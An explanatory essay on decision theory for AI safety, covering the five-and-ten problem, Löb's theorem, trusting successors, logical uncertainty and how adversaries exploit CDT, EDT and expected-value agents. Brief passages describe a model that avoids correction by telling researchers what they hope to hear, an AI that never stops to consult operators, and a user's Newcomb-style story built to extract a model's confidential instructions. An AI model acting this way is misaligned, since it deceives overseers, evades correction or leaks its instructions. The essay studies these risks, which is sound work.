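Without an account of logical counterfactuals, an agent can fail at a very easy choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe one between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Two short programs define the problem, and each can refer to the other's code. The universe program pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent program spends a long but limited time searching for proofs of statements of this form:

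"If I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*."

Here *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though it seems that no such proof could exist.

The reason lies partly in how logicians use "if". In formal logic, "if *A* then *B*" is false only when *A* is true and *B* is false. When *A* is false, the whole statement counts as true, whatever *B* happens to be. Now let *P* be the statement "If I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0." The argument runs as follows:

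1. Suppose there is a proof of *P* that the search can reach.
2. The agent finds it and, because 5 is more than 0, takes the $5.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of *P* is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of *P* is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
5. Therefore, if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
6. These steps use only facts about how the two programs work, so the agent's own proof system can reproduce them. It can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*".
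7. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove *P*.
8. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem dates from 1955. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) states it for Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers: if the system proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it already proves φ. A consistent system cannot prove every statement, so it cannot prove this implication for every statement, even if everything it does prove is true.

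The proof of the theorem uses a sentence *C* that refers to itself: "If *C* is provable, then *P*." Suppose *C* is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that *C* is provable. From this and *C* itself, it can prove *P*. So if *C* is provable, *P* is provable too. We are given that if *P* is provable, *P* is true. Hence if *C* is provable, *P* is true, which is what *C* states. This reasoning can be carried out within the system, so the system proves *C*. It can then prove that *C* is provable, and *P* follows.

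The agent in the five-and-ten problem makes no logical error, but it wrongly treats *P* as a guide to what would have happened if it had taken the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious counterfactual. More thinking won't correct the mistake, because *P* is made true by the agent's own choice to take the $5 and not the $10.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* argues that the example is rigged because the agent will act only on a proof of one arbitrary statement. This objection is fair for some versions. Demski and Garrabrant's agent considers every pair of payoffs and takes the $10 if it finds no proof, but they admit to a little cheating too. The agent takes the $5 because its code responds to a proof in favour of $5 and treats $10 as the default.

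### Attempted repairs

One possible fix is to have the agent search for proofs that compare the two actions, starting with the shortest, and act on the first it finds. This works in the simple version of the problem, because it takes only a few lines to prove that taking the $10 yields $10. It can fail if a programmer replaces the universe program with a convoluted one that does the same thing. The straightforward proof then has to work through the convolutions, while a spurious proof can bypass them and may be the shortest.

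Another hope is that real machines will stop searching before they find a spurious proof. Löb's original theorem places no limit on the length of proofs, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for systems with limited memory and speed. It is less clear how much searching a spurious proof would take to find. Levine lists as an open problem the closely related question of how long the shortest proof of the theorem's conclusion might be, given a proof of its premise of a certain length. If it were astronomically long, practical agents might never reach spurious proofs by this route.

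Another fix is to make the agent uncertain about its own action, since even an agent that knows its code perfectly can't be sure its hardware will run it correctly. This removes the division by zero but doesn't make the resulting beliefs sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the path on the left. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would also make it insane and cause many other things to go wrong. It therefore expects terrible results from going right, so it keeps going left.

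The agent could instead occasionally try each action at random and learn from what happens. It must not be able to predict when it will do this, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

Random exploration has two known problems. Benson-Tilsen notes that it can lead an agent to take potentially catastrophic actions just to see what happens. It can also mislead the agent about the results of a policy. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go well because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but a habit of stealing would keep the applicant from getting the job. An agent that learned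 from its random thefts could wrongly conclude that habitual stealing would go well too.

FDT avoids the five-and-ten mistake only if someone supplies the map of dependencies that the theory still lacks. The problem looks easy from outside because the observer has already divided the world into an agent and everything else. Demski and Garrabrant point out that making this division is most of the difficulty, and that the agent has to do it from inside the world.

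### Learning instead of proving

An otherwise safe system that reasons badly about counterfactuals could reject a safe option for an absurd reason. For example, an AI might have to choose between carrying out a risky plan and stopping to ask its operators. If it is certain that it never stops in such cases, it might conclude that stopping would mean it had malfunctioned, and that a malfunction would be worse than the plan. It would then never stop, so it would not learn that stopping was harmless.

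No language model works by searching for proofs about its own code, so a trained system is very unlikely to make the mistake in its original form. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that nobody can explain how any agent, including a human, gets this right, not to predict that the mistake will occur. Benson-Tilsen says that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, generally avoids the problem because the system explores. A looser form of the problem could remain in a system that learns mostly from records of its own past behaviour, because it has little evidence about actions it never took, and a strongly held false belief about them can last.

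Some recent theory deals with agents that learn about a world that includes themselves. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its actions and observations together as a single sequence, whereas ordinary AIXI treats its actions as coming from outside the world. Joint AIXI follows a kind of evidential decision theory (EDT), because each action it takes changes its beliefs about which world it is in.

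Wyeth and Hutter placed this agent in almost the simplest possible world, where each observation repeats the action before it. They proved that for some sequences of actions the agent never reliably learns the pattern. The probability it assigns to the correct series of observations shrinks towards zero, whereas ordinary AIXI's stays above a fixed positive value. This result is milder than the usual claim that such agents simply fail, because the proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and the agent might never choose such a sequence. A technical adjustment to the probabilities also lets the agent learn any deterministic world. Whether it would learn a world that involves chance is an open problem.

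Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an approach that uses reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that use that same oracle, and gives random answers when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI doesn't consider worlds that contain another AIXI, because AIXI isn't computable. A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. But it still needs unlimited computing power, so Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat improvements to its own reasoning.

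*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes an agent and its environment as one process. Two histories count as the same state if they give the same probabilities for all future actions and observations. The model has no outside inputs, so it predicts both what the agent will do and what it will see. To choose with it, the agent would have to condition on its own actions, but the resulting probabilities are undefined (0/0) for any action it is certain not to take. A better model of the agent therefore does not by itself supply the counterfactuals needed to compare actions.

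### Trusting a successor

An agent that can rewrite itself or build another agent has to judge a successor that may be smarter than it is. It can't do this by checking everything the successor would do, because if it could work out all of those actions in advance, the successor wouldn't be any smarter. Soares and Fallenstein call reasoning under this limit Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict minds smarter than our own.

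People can sometimes have good reason to trust a system without knowing exactly what it will do. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, did not know what moves it would play. As *Vingean reflection* explains, they knew how it searched through possible games, and had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would do so effectively.

An agent that wanted near-certainty might try to turn this into a proof. Suppose the parent uses some proof system, and plans a successor that uses the same system and acts only when it has proved its action safe. The parent's argument would be:

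- The successor takes an action only if it has proved "this action is safe".
- Whatever the successor proves is true.
- Therefore, whatever the successor does is safe.

When a parent agent and its successor use the same proof system, the parent can approve the successor by trusting its proofs only if it proves, for every action, that if the system proves the action is safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this also proves that the action is safe, so it would prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. A parent with a consistent proof system therefore cannot approve the successor this way, even if the successor reasons exactly as the parent does. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

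The parent could avoid this problem by building a successor with a weaker proof system, since a strong system can prove a weaker one sound. But if every generation did this, each could prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of self-improvement. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two earlier constructions in which each agent in an infinite sequence can justify activating the next, and none falls below a set level of strength. It also considers restricted delegation, in which the second agent may think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, that could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

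Dropping the demand for proof creates the opposite problem. In the procrastination paradox, an agent has to press a button eventually and trusts its future self to do it. Waiting until tomorrow then looks as good as pressing it today. The agent reasons the same way every day, so it never presses the button. Demski and Garrabrant say a good theory has to avoid both problems, and that the results available in 2019 covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that look for an outcome above some threshold rather than the best one.

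Soares and Fallenstein argued that many of the obstacles found in formal logic carry over to early attempts at combining it with probability, which practical agents will need to use. These obstacles also affect more ordinary models of agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning, and proposes two replacements.

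More recent work gives the sceptics some support. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, though he did not show that such agents would preserve themselves. The paper sketches such results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory. It looks for conditions under which an agent "tiles", meaning it keeps its important properties as it changes.

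These results require the agent to know something about how its future self will choose. A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, considers the case where that knowledge is slightly wrong. The error carries through to the final result without growing, which is encouraging. But unless the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, the agent may still have reason to change itself in ways that lose the property. Using probability therefore removes the logical contradiction, but the agent still needs good evidence about a future self it can't fully predict.

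If a safe system answered this question badly, it might reject every improvement, including corrections from its developers, or approve a successor with subtly different goals. Small risks add up when changes are frequent. If each modification independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the system's goals, the goals would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand modifications.

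A trained system that helped to build its successor would face this practical question. It would run into Löb's theorem only if someone asked for a proof of the kind above, and developers of trained models rely on tests instead. The obstacle therefore matters mainly to people who think tests are too weak for repeated self-improvement. A reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with tiling research, suggested a less ambitious approach: keep part of the learning algorithm fixed, and let the AI become very capable without rewriting that part. This looks sensible as long as people can keep that part fixed, but it doesn't protect them from a successor that the AI builds separately.

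### Deciding before the calculation is finished

Standard probability theory covers uncertainty about the world but not about the results of a calculation, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difference with a box containing an elaborate mechanism that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone might not know which mechanism is in the box, but even someone with the full blueprint might not know where the ball will come out, because the mechanism is too complicated to follow. Real agents face this second kind of uncertainty whenever they wonder how a plan will turn out or what a piece of software will do.

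Assigning probabilities to unproved statements is hard. Gödel showed that if a consistent system is strong enough for arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved within it. A related result is that no computable set of probabilities can be fully consistent with the consequences of such a system, so a practical agent's probabilities must be inconsistent somewhere. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the natural approach, starting with rough probabilities and updating them on each new proof, can leave the agent's beliefs swinging back and forth forever, because none of its starting hypotheses was correct.

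The main positive result is logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. Levine describes it as a stock market for mathematical statements. Each day, the agent gives each statement a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability, while a slow process keeps proving new theorems. The prices are good if no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits from them. If the agent kept overpricing some recognisable kind of statement, a trader could exploit this, so the prices have to adjust. The agent can therefore have sensible beliefs about a distant digit of π well before it can calculate it.

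An agent that has beliefs still has to make decisions, and Benson-Tilsen lists several difficulties with this. The agent needs to choose which calculations are worth running, given the computation they require and how much they might improve its decision, and there is no general theory of how to do this. It might also give too much weight to possibilities that are hard to rule out. If a plan has a one in a million chance of producing a billion units of value, its expected value is 1,000 units, which is more than that of a safe plan worth 100. The agent might take the gamble only because it hasn't yet proved that the payoff is impossible. Benson-Tilsen suspects that logical induction may already prevent this.

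The agent may be unsure of its goals in the same way. Some proposals would have an AI pursue whatever people would want after long reflection. No AI could finish calculating that, so it would have to act on an estimate, and a poor estimate could make it confidently pursue the wrong thing.

Updateless agents also have trouble with uncertainty about mathematics. In the counterfactual mugging, such an agent pays because paying looked like the better policy before the coin landed. Whether a distant digit of π is even or odd can take the place of the coin. Before the agent calculates the digit, both answers seem equally likely, and paying looks just as good. Once it has calculated the digit, it knows that the other answer was never logically possible. Updateless reasoning seems to require the agent to ignore what it has calculated, but an agent that ignored all its calculations could not reason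 at all. Benson-Tilsen says it is unclear how to be updateless about logical facts, or when an agent should follow a policy that it picked when it knew less mathematics.

Choosing the policy early also takes more computation. An agent with three possible actions has three options to compare, but if it has to plan a response to each of ten possible observations, it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies to compare. Updateless reasoning gives this larger task to the earlier version of the agent, which knows less and may have less computing power. If the earlier version chooses a bad policy, a later version that follows it will carry out the mistake.

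Trained systems face logical uncertainty. A chess program has to move before it has examined every line of play, and a language model has to answer before it has worked through every consequence of its answer. Training gives them workable ways to handle this without any theory, but these are reliable only on problems like those in training. That is a danger for a safe system because judging how far to trust an unfinished calculation matters most when a plan has large and unfamiliar consequences.

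### Thinking as a physical process

An agent's reasoning also happens in the world and can affect it. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of an agent whose circuits will overheat if it thinks too hard. The agent should take this into account, but there is no general theory of how to do so. Reinforcement learning ought to correct such failures if they occur during training, since the system can then learn from the bad results.

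Training cannot correct a failure that interrupts it. Suppose a system can take an action that crashes the computer it is learning on. The crash prevents the system from receiving a penalty, so training never discourages the action. The worst outcomes are then missing from the data developers use to teach the system to avoid them. This problem can arise without proof search or perfect self-knowledge, so a trained system could run into it. Developers can record the crashes they anticipate from outside the system and penalise them later, but they can't learn from the system's own experience which crashes they have missed.

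## How a question put by another agent differs from a research question

A circuit that overheats when an agent thinks too hard is a problem for the agent whether or not anyone else knows about it. But another agent that knows about the weakness can control how often the circuit overheats by sending puzzles that trigger it.

Research agendas rarely separate questions put by another agent from research questions. *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* lists logical counterfactuals next to the behaviour of agents who can read each other's code, though only the second topic requires another agent. It also includes the question of how two AIs that want to merge should combine their preferences. One reader found this odd, since the AIs would presumably do it however they wanted. Dai replied that he mostly meant how people should program them to do it. He added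 that some safety schemes have an AI consult its operator when it is unsure about something with large consequences, so an operator might have to answer the question too. The operator would have to reply while the AI waited, without the years a philosopher could spend on the question.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, came close to stating the difference in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), where he asked which of two devils a scientist faces. The Augustinian devil is only the measure of our own weakness. It may take all our effort to uncover, but it does not then change its ways to confuse us. The Manichaean devil is an opponent who wants to win, so he bluffs, keeps his policy secret and changes it if we start to work it out. Wiener thought that nature resembles the Augustinian devil, and that scientists who get used to such an honourable enemy become easy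 victims for unprincipled people.

Wiener had physicists and chess players in mind, and there is no standard version of the distinction for AI systems. Four tests capture most of it:

- Who selects the question?
- Can the answer wait?
- Can anyone correct a mistake afterwards?
- Does the expected answer affect whether anyone asks the question at all?

A research question is purest when nobody with a stake in the answer chose it, it has no deadline, mistakes can be reversed, and it would exist whatever answer people expected. Many real questions fall somewhere between this and a question put by another agent.

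### Who selects the question

Take a decision procedure that gives the wrong answer to one problem in 1,000. If problems arrive at random, it errs 0.1% of the time. Suppose each right answer earns its owner $100 and each wrong one costs $10,000. On average, a problem is worth:

0.999 × $100 − 0.001 × $10,000 = $89.90

The owner has good reason to keep using the procedure. Now suppose someone else collects the $10,000 whenever it fails, and has a copy to test. She tries random problems until the copy gets one wrong. Her chance of finding such a problem within *n* tries is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 tries and 99% for 5,000. She can then pose that problem every time, and the procedure will nearly always err, even though nobody has changed it.

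At 10 cents a try, her search costs about $100 on average. If the owner made the procedure a thousand times more reliable, the search would cost about $100,000, which is more than she could gain from one failure. That might protect a single machine. But Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI software is easy to duplicate, so developers can spread the cost of training over millions of instances. A problem that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. If a thousand copies are in use, she could gain $10 million, which makes the search worth its cost again.

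She does need a way to practise and a way to give the real system the problem it fails on. Developers can make both harder by limiting access or watching for repeated probing. Someone who understands the procedure well may not need to practise, because she can work out where it fails.

Computer security has long had to deal with this. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham discuss protocols for identifying users and authenticating transactions. A protocol may involve only two to five messages, so it looks easy to get right, yet people routinely find bugs in well-known protocols years after publication. Anderson and Needham blame a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will. They compare designing these protocols to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

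### Deadlines and mistakes

Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem since 1969 without having to settle it. Wiener's physicist can also take as long as he needs, because nature will not change its behavior in response to his methods. But another agent can set a deadline, and failing to answer by then may have the same effect as giving an answer.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives both drivers 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. A driver who is still working out the rational choice when the cars meet has, in effect, chosen to go straight. Some deadlines are bluffs, though, and a system that can delay its reply without losing much is under much less pressure.

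Wiener thought that a scientist's work depends on his best moments and a chess player's on his worst, because an alert opponent will punish a single slip. If someone makes ten independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, while the chance that all ten succeed is 0.1%. A researcher who can recognise the right answer needs only one success, but a player whose opponent exploits every error needs all ten. Wiener admitted that he might be biased, since he had done effective work in science while carelessness kept spoiling his chess.

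Decision theory fits this picture less well than physics does, because no experiment can show which of ten attempts is the good one. Defenders of FDT could revise it after MacAskill and Schwarz criticised it, and they lost nothing by publishing an imperfect version. But a philosophical mistake can also survive for decades because nobody can prove it is a mistake.

A system can recover from some mistakes it makes against an opponent. A chess player can study a lost game and play the next one better, and a system that handles thousands of small deals can learn from the bad ones. The danger comes from actions that nobody can reverse and from stakes so large that the system would not get a second chance.

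### When the expected answer decides who gets asked

A philosophy lecturer who presents Newcomb's problem to a seminar asks everyone, whatever answers she expects. The students can use the usual figures for a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

Now suppose a businesswoman offers the same boxes for real. She is just as good at predicting people, follows the same rule for filling the opaque box, and pays the prizes herself. She charges $2,000 to play. Everything she says about the boxes is true, but she chooses whom to invite. She would have to pay $1,000,000 to anyone she expects to take one box, so she invites only people she expects to take both. Under her rule, she leaves the opaque box empty for these guests. Those who take both boxes pay $2,000 and get $1,000 back. The few she has misjudged take only the empty box and lose the full $2,000.

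A two-boxer who relies on the seminar's figures will think the game is worth $11,000 and gladly pay to play. But $10,010 of that comes from the 1% chance that the predictor wrongly expects them to take one box and puts the million in. The businesswoman doesn't invite anyone she wrongly expects to take one box, so no guest ever finds the million.

CDT, EDT and FDT all agree that anyone who knows how the host picks her guests should decline, because the invitation shows that the opaque box is empty. The seminar's dispute over whether to take one box or two is irrelevant here, and the agent needed to ask why she had received the offer.

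An agent can also make a good offer because of the answer it expects. The driver in Parfit's desert gives lifts only to people he expects to pay, which helps a traveller who keeps her word. Threats can depend on the expected answer too. As Clifton notes, carrying out a threat has a downside for the agent that made it, so an agent that expects a refusal has less reason to threaten.

### Adversaries, competitors and collaborators

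The harm a counterpart's influence does depends on what the counterpart wants. An adversary gains from the system's loss. A competitor wants a larger share at the system's expense but also wants a deal, because both sides would do worse without one. A collaborator gains when the system gains. These terms describe incentives, so a charming fraudster is still an adversary, and a rude engineer who wants the system's plan to work is still a collaborator.

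Hammond and colleagues use a related division to classify the ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goal. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market. Hammond and colleagues stress that aligning each AI with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge, so a competitor may be a well-aligned system that works for someone else. Collaboration can also harm other people. For example, two pricing programs that raise prices together both gain, while their customers pay more.

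Clifton uses an example from the political scientist Robert Powell to show why competitors want a deal. Two countries claim a territory worth 100 to each of them. The first country would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 20 in the fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to the first country and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to the second. If both trust a simulator that gives the same odds, they can let a single simulated war decide who gets the territory. Neither side then loses the 20, so the values rise to 60 and 40.

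The first country would still prefer a lottery that gave it a 75% chance. The second would accept that over war, since a 25% chance is better than the 20% that war is worth to it. Both countries would do better with any lottery that gives the first between a 40% and an 80% chance than by fighting, but they compete over where in that range to settle. With a pure adversary there is no such range, because anything that makes the system better off makes the adversary worse off. Pure adversaries are probably uncommon, since even a thief would usually rather avoid a fight.

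Collaborators can also miss the outcome they both like best because each doubts that the other will cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, another of Clifton's games, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets nothing and the other gets 2. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability *q* can expect 3*q* on average from cooperating and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q* from not cooperating, so she should cooperate only if *q* is more than one half.

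### How a counterpart changes category

If the two countries make a deal before they fight, they save 40 between them, because each avoids spending 20 on the war. Once they have spent it, only the territory worth 100 is left to divide, and one side can gain only what the other loses. The competitors have become adversaries, although each still wants the same thing as before. If they agree to use the simulator instead of fighting, they collaborate to keep it running, though each might still like to rig it.

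A counterpart can also be a competitor and a collaborator at once. A buyer's AI and a seller's AI may compete over the price of a shipment while working together to get it delivered on time. The buyer may later give its AI new instructions, or an attacker may take control of it. Hammond and colleagues include vulnerable AI agents among the security risks of multi-agent systems. An adversary also often has good reason to pose as a collaborator from the start.

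A system that classifies a counterpart only at the start may later rely on an outdated or false judgement. It would be safer for the system to check again before each step it cannot undo, and to ask what the counterpart would now gain if that step were a mistake.

### Hard cases

Selection can do damage even when no other agent is involved. Suppose an AI estimates the value of a million plans and carries out the one with the highest estimate. Some of its estimates are too high, and the plan it picks will tend to be one of those. The AI's own search finds its errors, much as an adversary's would. A low average error rate is therefore not enough to make a powerful planner safe.

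Developers also pay people to look for inputs that make a model misbehave. Like an adversary, these testers select cases where the model fails, but they want the developer to fix the failures, and a controlled test limits the damage. This is research for the developer, but a model that wanted to avoid correction would be in a different position, since its answers would affect whether the developer retrained it. The same is true when researchers use Newcomb's problem to find out which decision theory a language model favours, and a model that knew which answer they hoped for might give that answer.

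Thought experiments from users are harder to classify. Suppose a user describes a predictor that has already rewarded every agent that would reveal its confidential instructions, and asks a language model whether a one-boxer would reveal them. The model answers yes, and the user then asks for the model's own instructions. The user chose the story to lead to this request. The user can also restart the conversation and try thousands of wordings, while a model with no memory of earlier attempts treats each one as the first.

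Refusing to discuss such stories would be an overreaction, because most people who ask about Newcomb's problem are probably just curious. The model can treat the story as a research question as long as it is only being asked for an opinion. It should treat the request that follows as a new question from someone who has a stake in the reply. Keeping the two apart is difficult because a language model generates each answer from text that includes its earlier answers.

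Publishing the answer to a research question can give rivals something they can use. Suppose researchers prove that a widely used negotiating agent will accept any offer of at least $21 out of $100. A cautious counterpart who might have offered $40 to be safe reads the proof and offers $21. The researchers could take their time over the proof and correct its mistakes, but they cannot make rivals forget it. Wiener cites John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, on the value of being hard to predict. A poker player bluffs partly so that opponents cannot win by being certain he won't bluff.

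Secrecy also carries a risk, because a flaw that friendly readers might have caught in a published result is more likely to remain until an attacker finds it. Whether to publish depends largely on how specific the result is. Rivals can do little against any one system with a general theorem about bargaining, but they can profit immediately from learning the exact offer at which that system gives in.

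## Questions from adversaries: threats and exploitative offers

An adversary who knows how a system makes decisions can design an offer that exploits it without lying. In the clearest examples, the target knows all the rules and reasons correctly by the standards of its own decision theory, but still loses money.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. A buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. The buyer and seller both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

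Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of holding the money, so on average he gets 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. EDT and FDT agents both see this and buy nothing.

A CDT agent reasons that he cannot change what is in the boxes, so he relies on the probabilities he held before taking his own choice into account. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy the first box or the second, and *p*₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. The three add up to 1. The first box is full if she predicted the second or neither, and the second is full if she predicted the first or neither:

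P(first box full) + P(second box full) = (*p*₀ + *p*₂) + (*p*₀ + *p*₁) = 1 + *p*₀

The sum is at least 1, so he must think that one of the boxes has at least a 50% chance of being full. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can say that the predictor gave him a worse set of options. The buyer here has a weaker excuse, because he could have declined and lost nothing. The seller also profits, so she has a reason to set up the arrangement. Unlike the guests in the invitation-only version of Newcomb's problem, the buyer already knows why he received the offer, but knowing this doesn't help him.

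In a second version, the buyer loses money for certain, not just on average. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's offer for $0.20. The buyer cannot commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday. He treats his own future choice like any other fact about the world, so he expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. He therefore pays the $0.20, which he could have kept by turning down both offers.

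Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, similarly argues that CDT can lead to a guaranteed loss over a series of choices. He blames the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering, one that leaves out evidence any observer could see.

### What defenders of CDT say

The best defence would be to show that nobody could set this trap. Neal raises the possibility that the offer can't be made in practice, but leaves the question open. The seller doesn't need much skill, though. Suppose she guesses which box the buyer will take with 55% accuracy, leaves that box empty and puts $2.10 in the other. The buyer still expects to gain at least 5 cents, while she makes $1 − 0.45 × $2.10, or about 5 cents, on average per sale. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against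 people and had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A seller with the source code of a deterministic AI could predict it perfectly.

A buyer with a coin that the seller cannot predict would do better. If she fills one box and he picks at random, he gains $0.50 on average. But according to CDT, tossing the coin is never strictly better than picking the more promising box, so some CDT agents won't toss it. The seller could also watch for a coin toss and empty the boxes if she sees one.

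In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT, properly understood, recommends buying a box. In the version he prefers, an option must still look best at the moment of choosing it. As the buyer leans towards the first box, he gains evidence that the seller predicted this and filled the second, so he starts to favour the second. Declining is no more stable, because a buyer who expects to decline should think that both boxes are probably full. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average. If she can, no choice is stable, though Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box.

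This is a good answer for a person but less helpful for software. An adversary with a copy of the program can run it to see how its indecision ends, and in that case Schwarz's theory gives no stable recommendation.

Other defenders change the theory. Under one proposal, the agent follows on Tuesday whatever policy CDT would have chosen on Monday. This saves the $0.20 but makes no difference when there is only one decision, so the agent still buys a box in the original offer. The proposal also makes trivial earlier choices matter. An agent who decided on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, before a predictor examined him on Friday, might take one box in Newcomb's problem on Saturday when he would otherwise have taken two. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, develops a related idea in reply to an argument by the philosopher Jack Spencer.

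Another proposal gives the buyer several sets of probabilities, including one in which the first box is probably empty and one in which the second is. He judges each option by the set that makes it look worst. Both boxes then look like bad purchases, so he buys neither, but he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The proposal works, although an agent that always assumes the worst will also turn down some good bets.

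Some defenders of CDT accept the losses. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow presents a sequence of choices that appears to leave CDT agents poor in the long run, but he urges caution about what this shows. An agent takes one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next. A reliable predictor arranges the contents so that CDT recommends swapping whichever box the agent took. If the predictor never errs, a CDT agent ends up with an empty box and loses $60, while an EDT agent keeps the first box and breaks even. According to Schwarz, Gallow compares the agent at different times to separate people who can ruin one another without any of them being irrational. Schwarz doubts this, since the agent wants the same total payoff at each time. He thinks the setup favours EDT agents as Newcomb's problem does.

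Oesterheld and Conitzer call their offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. It is a serious problem for a textbook CDT agent that others can read and that cannot commit in advance, but many systems could commit. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a two-boxer who sees exploitation coming can commit to resisting it, which is consistent with CDT because the commitment has causal effects. The danger is therefore greatest when the offer comes as a surprise.

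### A demand built for an EDT agent

An EDT agent is safe from the box seller, but other adversaries can exploit it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an AI that trades shares and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for her honesty has the AI's source code. Suppose she finds out whether there will be a scandal, and sends a demand for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. She explains all this in the message.

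Once the message arrives, paying would mean that there is no scandal and the AI loses only $100 million, while refusing would mean that there is a scandal and the AI loses $150 million. The EDT agent therefore pays, although the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal.

The mistake is obvious when the two policies are compared before any message arrives. An AI whose policy is to pay loses an average of $100.2 million, since it loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest. An AI whose policy is to refuse gets the researcher's message only when there is a scandal, and loses an average of $0.6 million. CDT and FDT agents both refuse.

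FDT therefore avoids both traps, which counts in its favour. But nobody has shown that it has no weaknesses of its own, and without an account of logical counterfactuals, it is hard even to check how an FDT agent would respond to an unfamiliar offer.

### Pascal's mugging

Some adversaries can exploit an agent knowing only that it multiplies probabilities by utilities. Yudkowsky described the standard case in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue called "Pascal's Mugging". In one version, a stranger asks for $5 and threatens to use powers from outside our universe to kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it.

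Suppose the target thinks that $5 given to charity would save a thousandth of a life on average, and that the stranger's story has one chance in 10²⁰ of being true. If the stranger threatens 10¹⁸ people, paying him saves an expected 10⁻²⁰ × 10¹⁸ = 0.01 lives, ten times as much as the donation. If the target is more sceptical, the stranger can name a larger number. An agent can also be misled by a plan whose huge payoff it hasn't ruled out, but the plan's payoff stays the same however sceptical the agent is.

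Doubt protects the target only if the doubt grows at least as fast as the stakes. The usual preference for simple hypotheses does not ensure this. "Ten to the power of ten to the power of a hundred" is a short description of a number too long to write out, so an adversary who names it raises the stakes enormously while making the story only a little more complicated.

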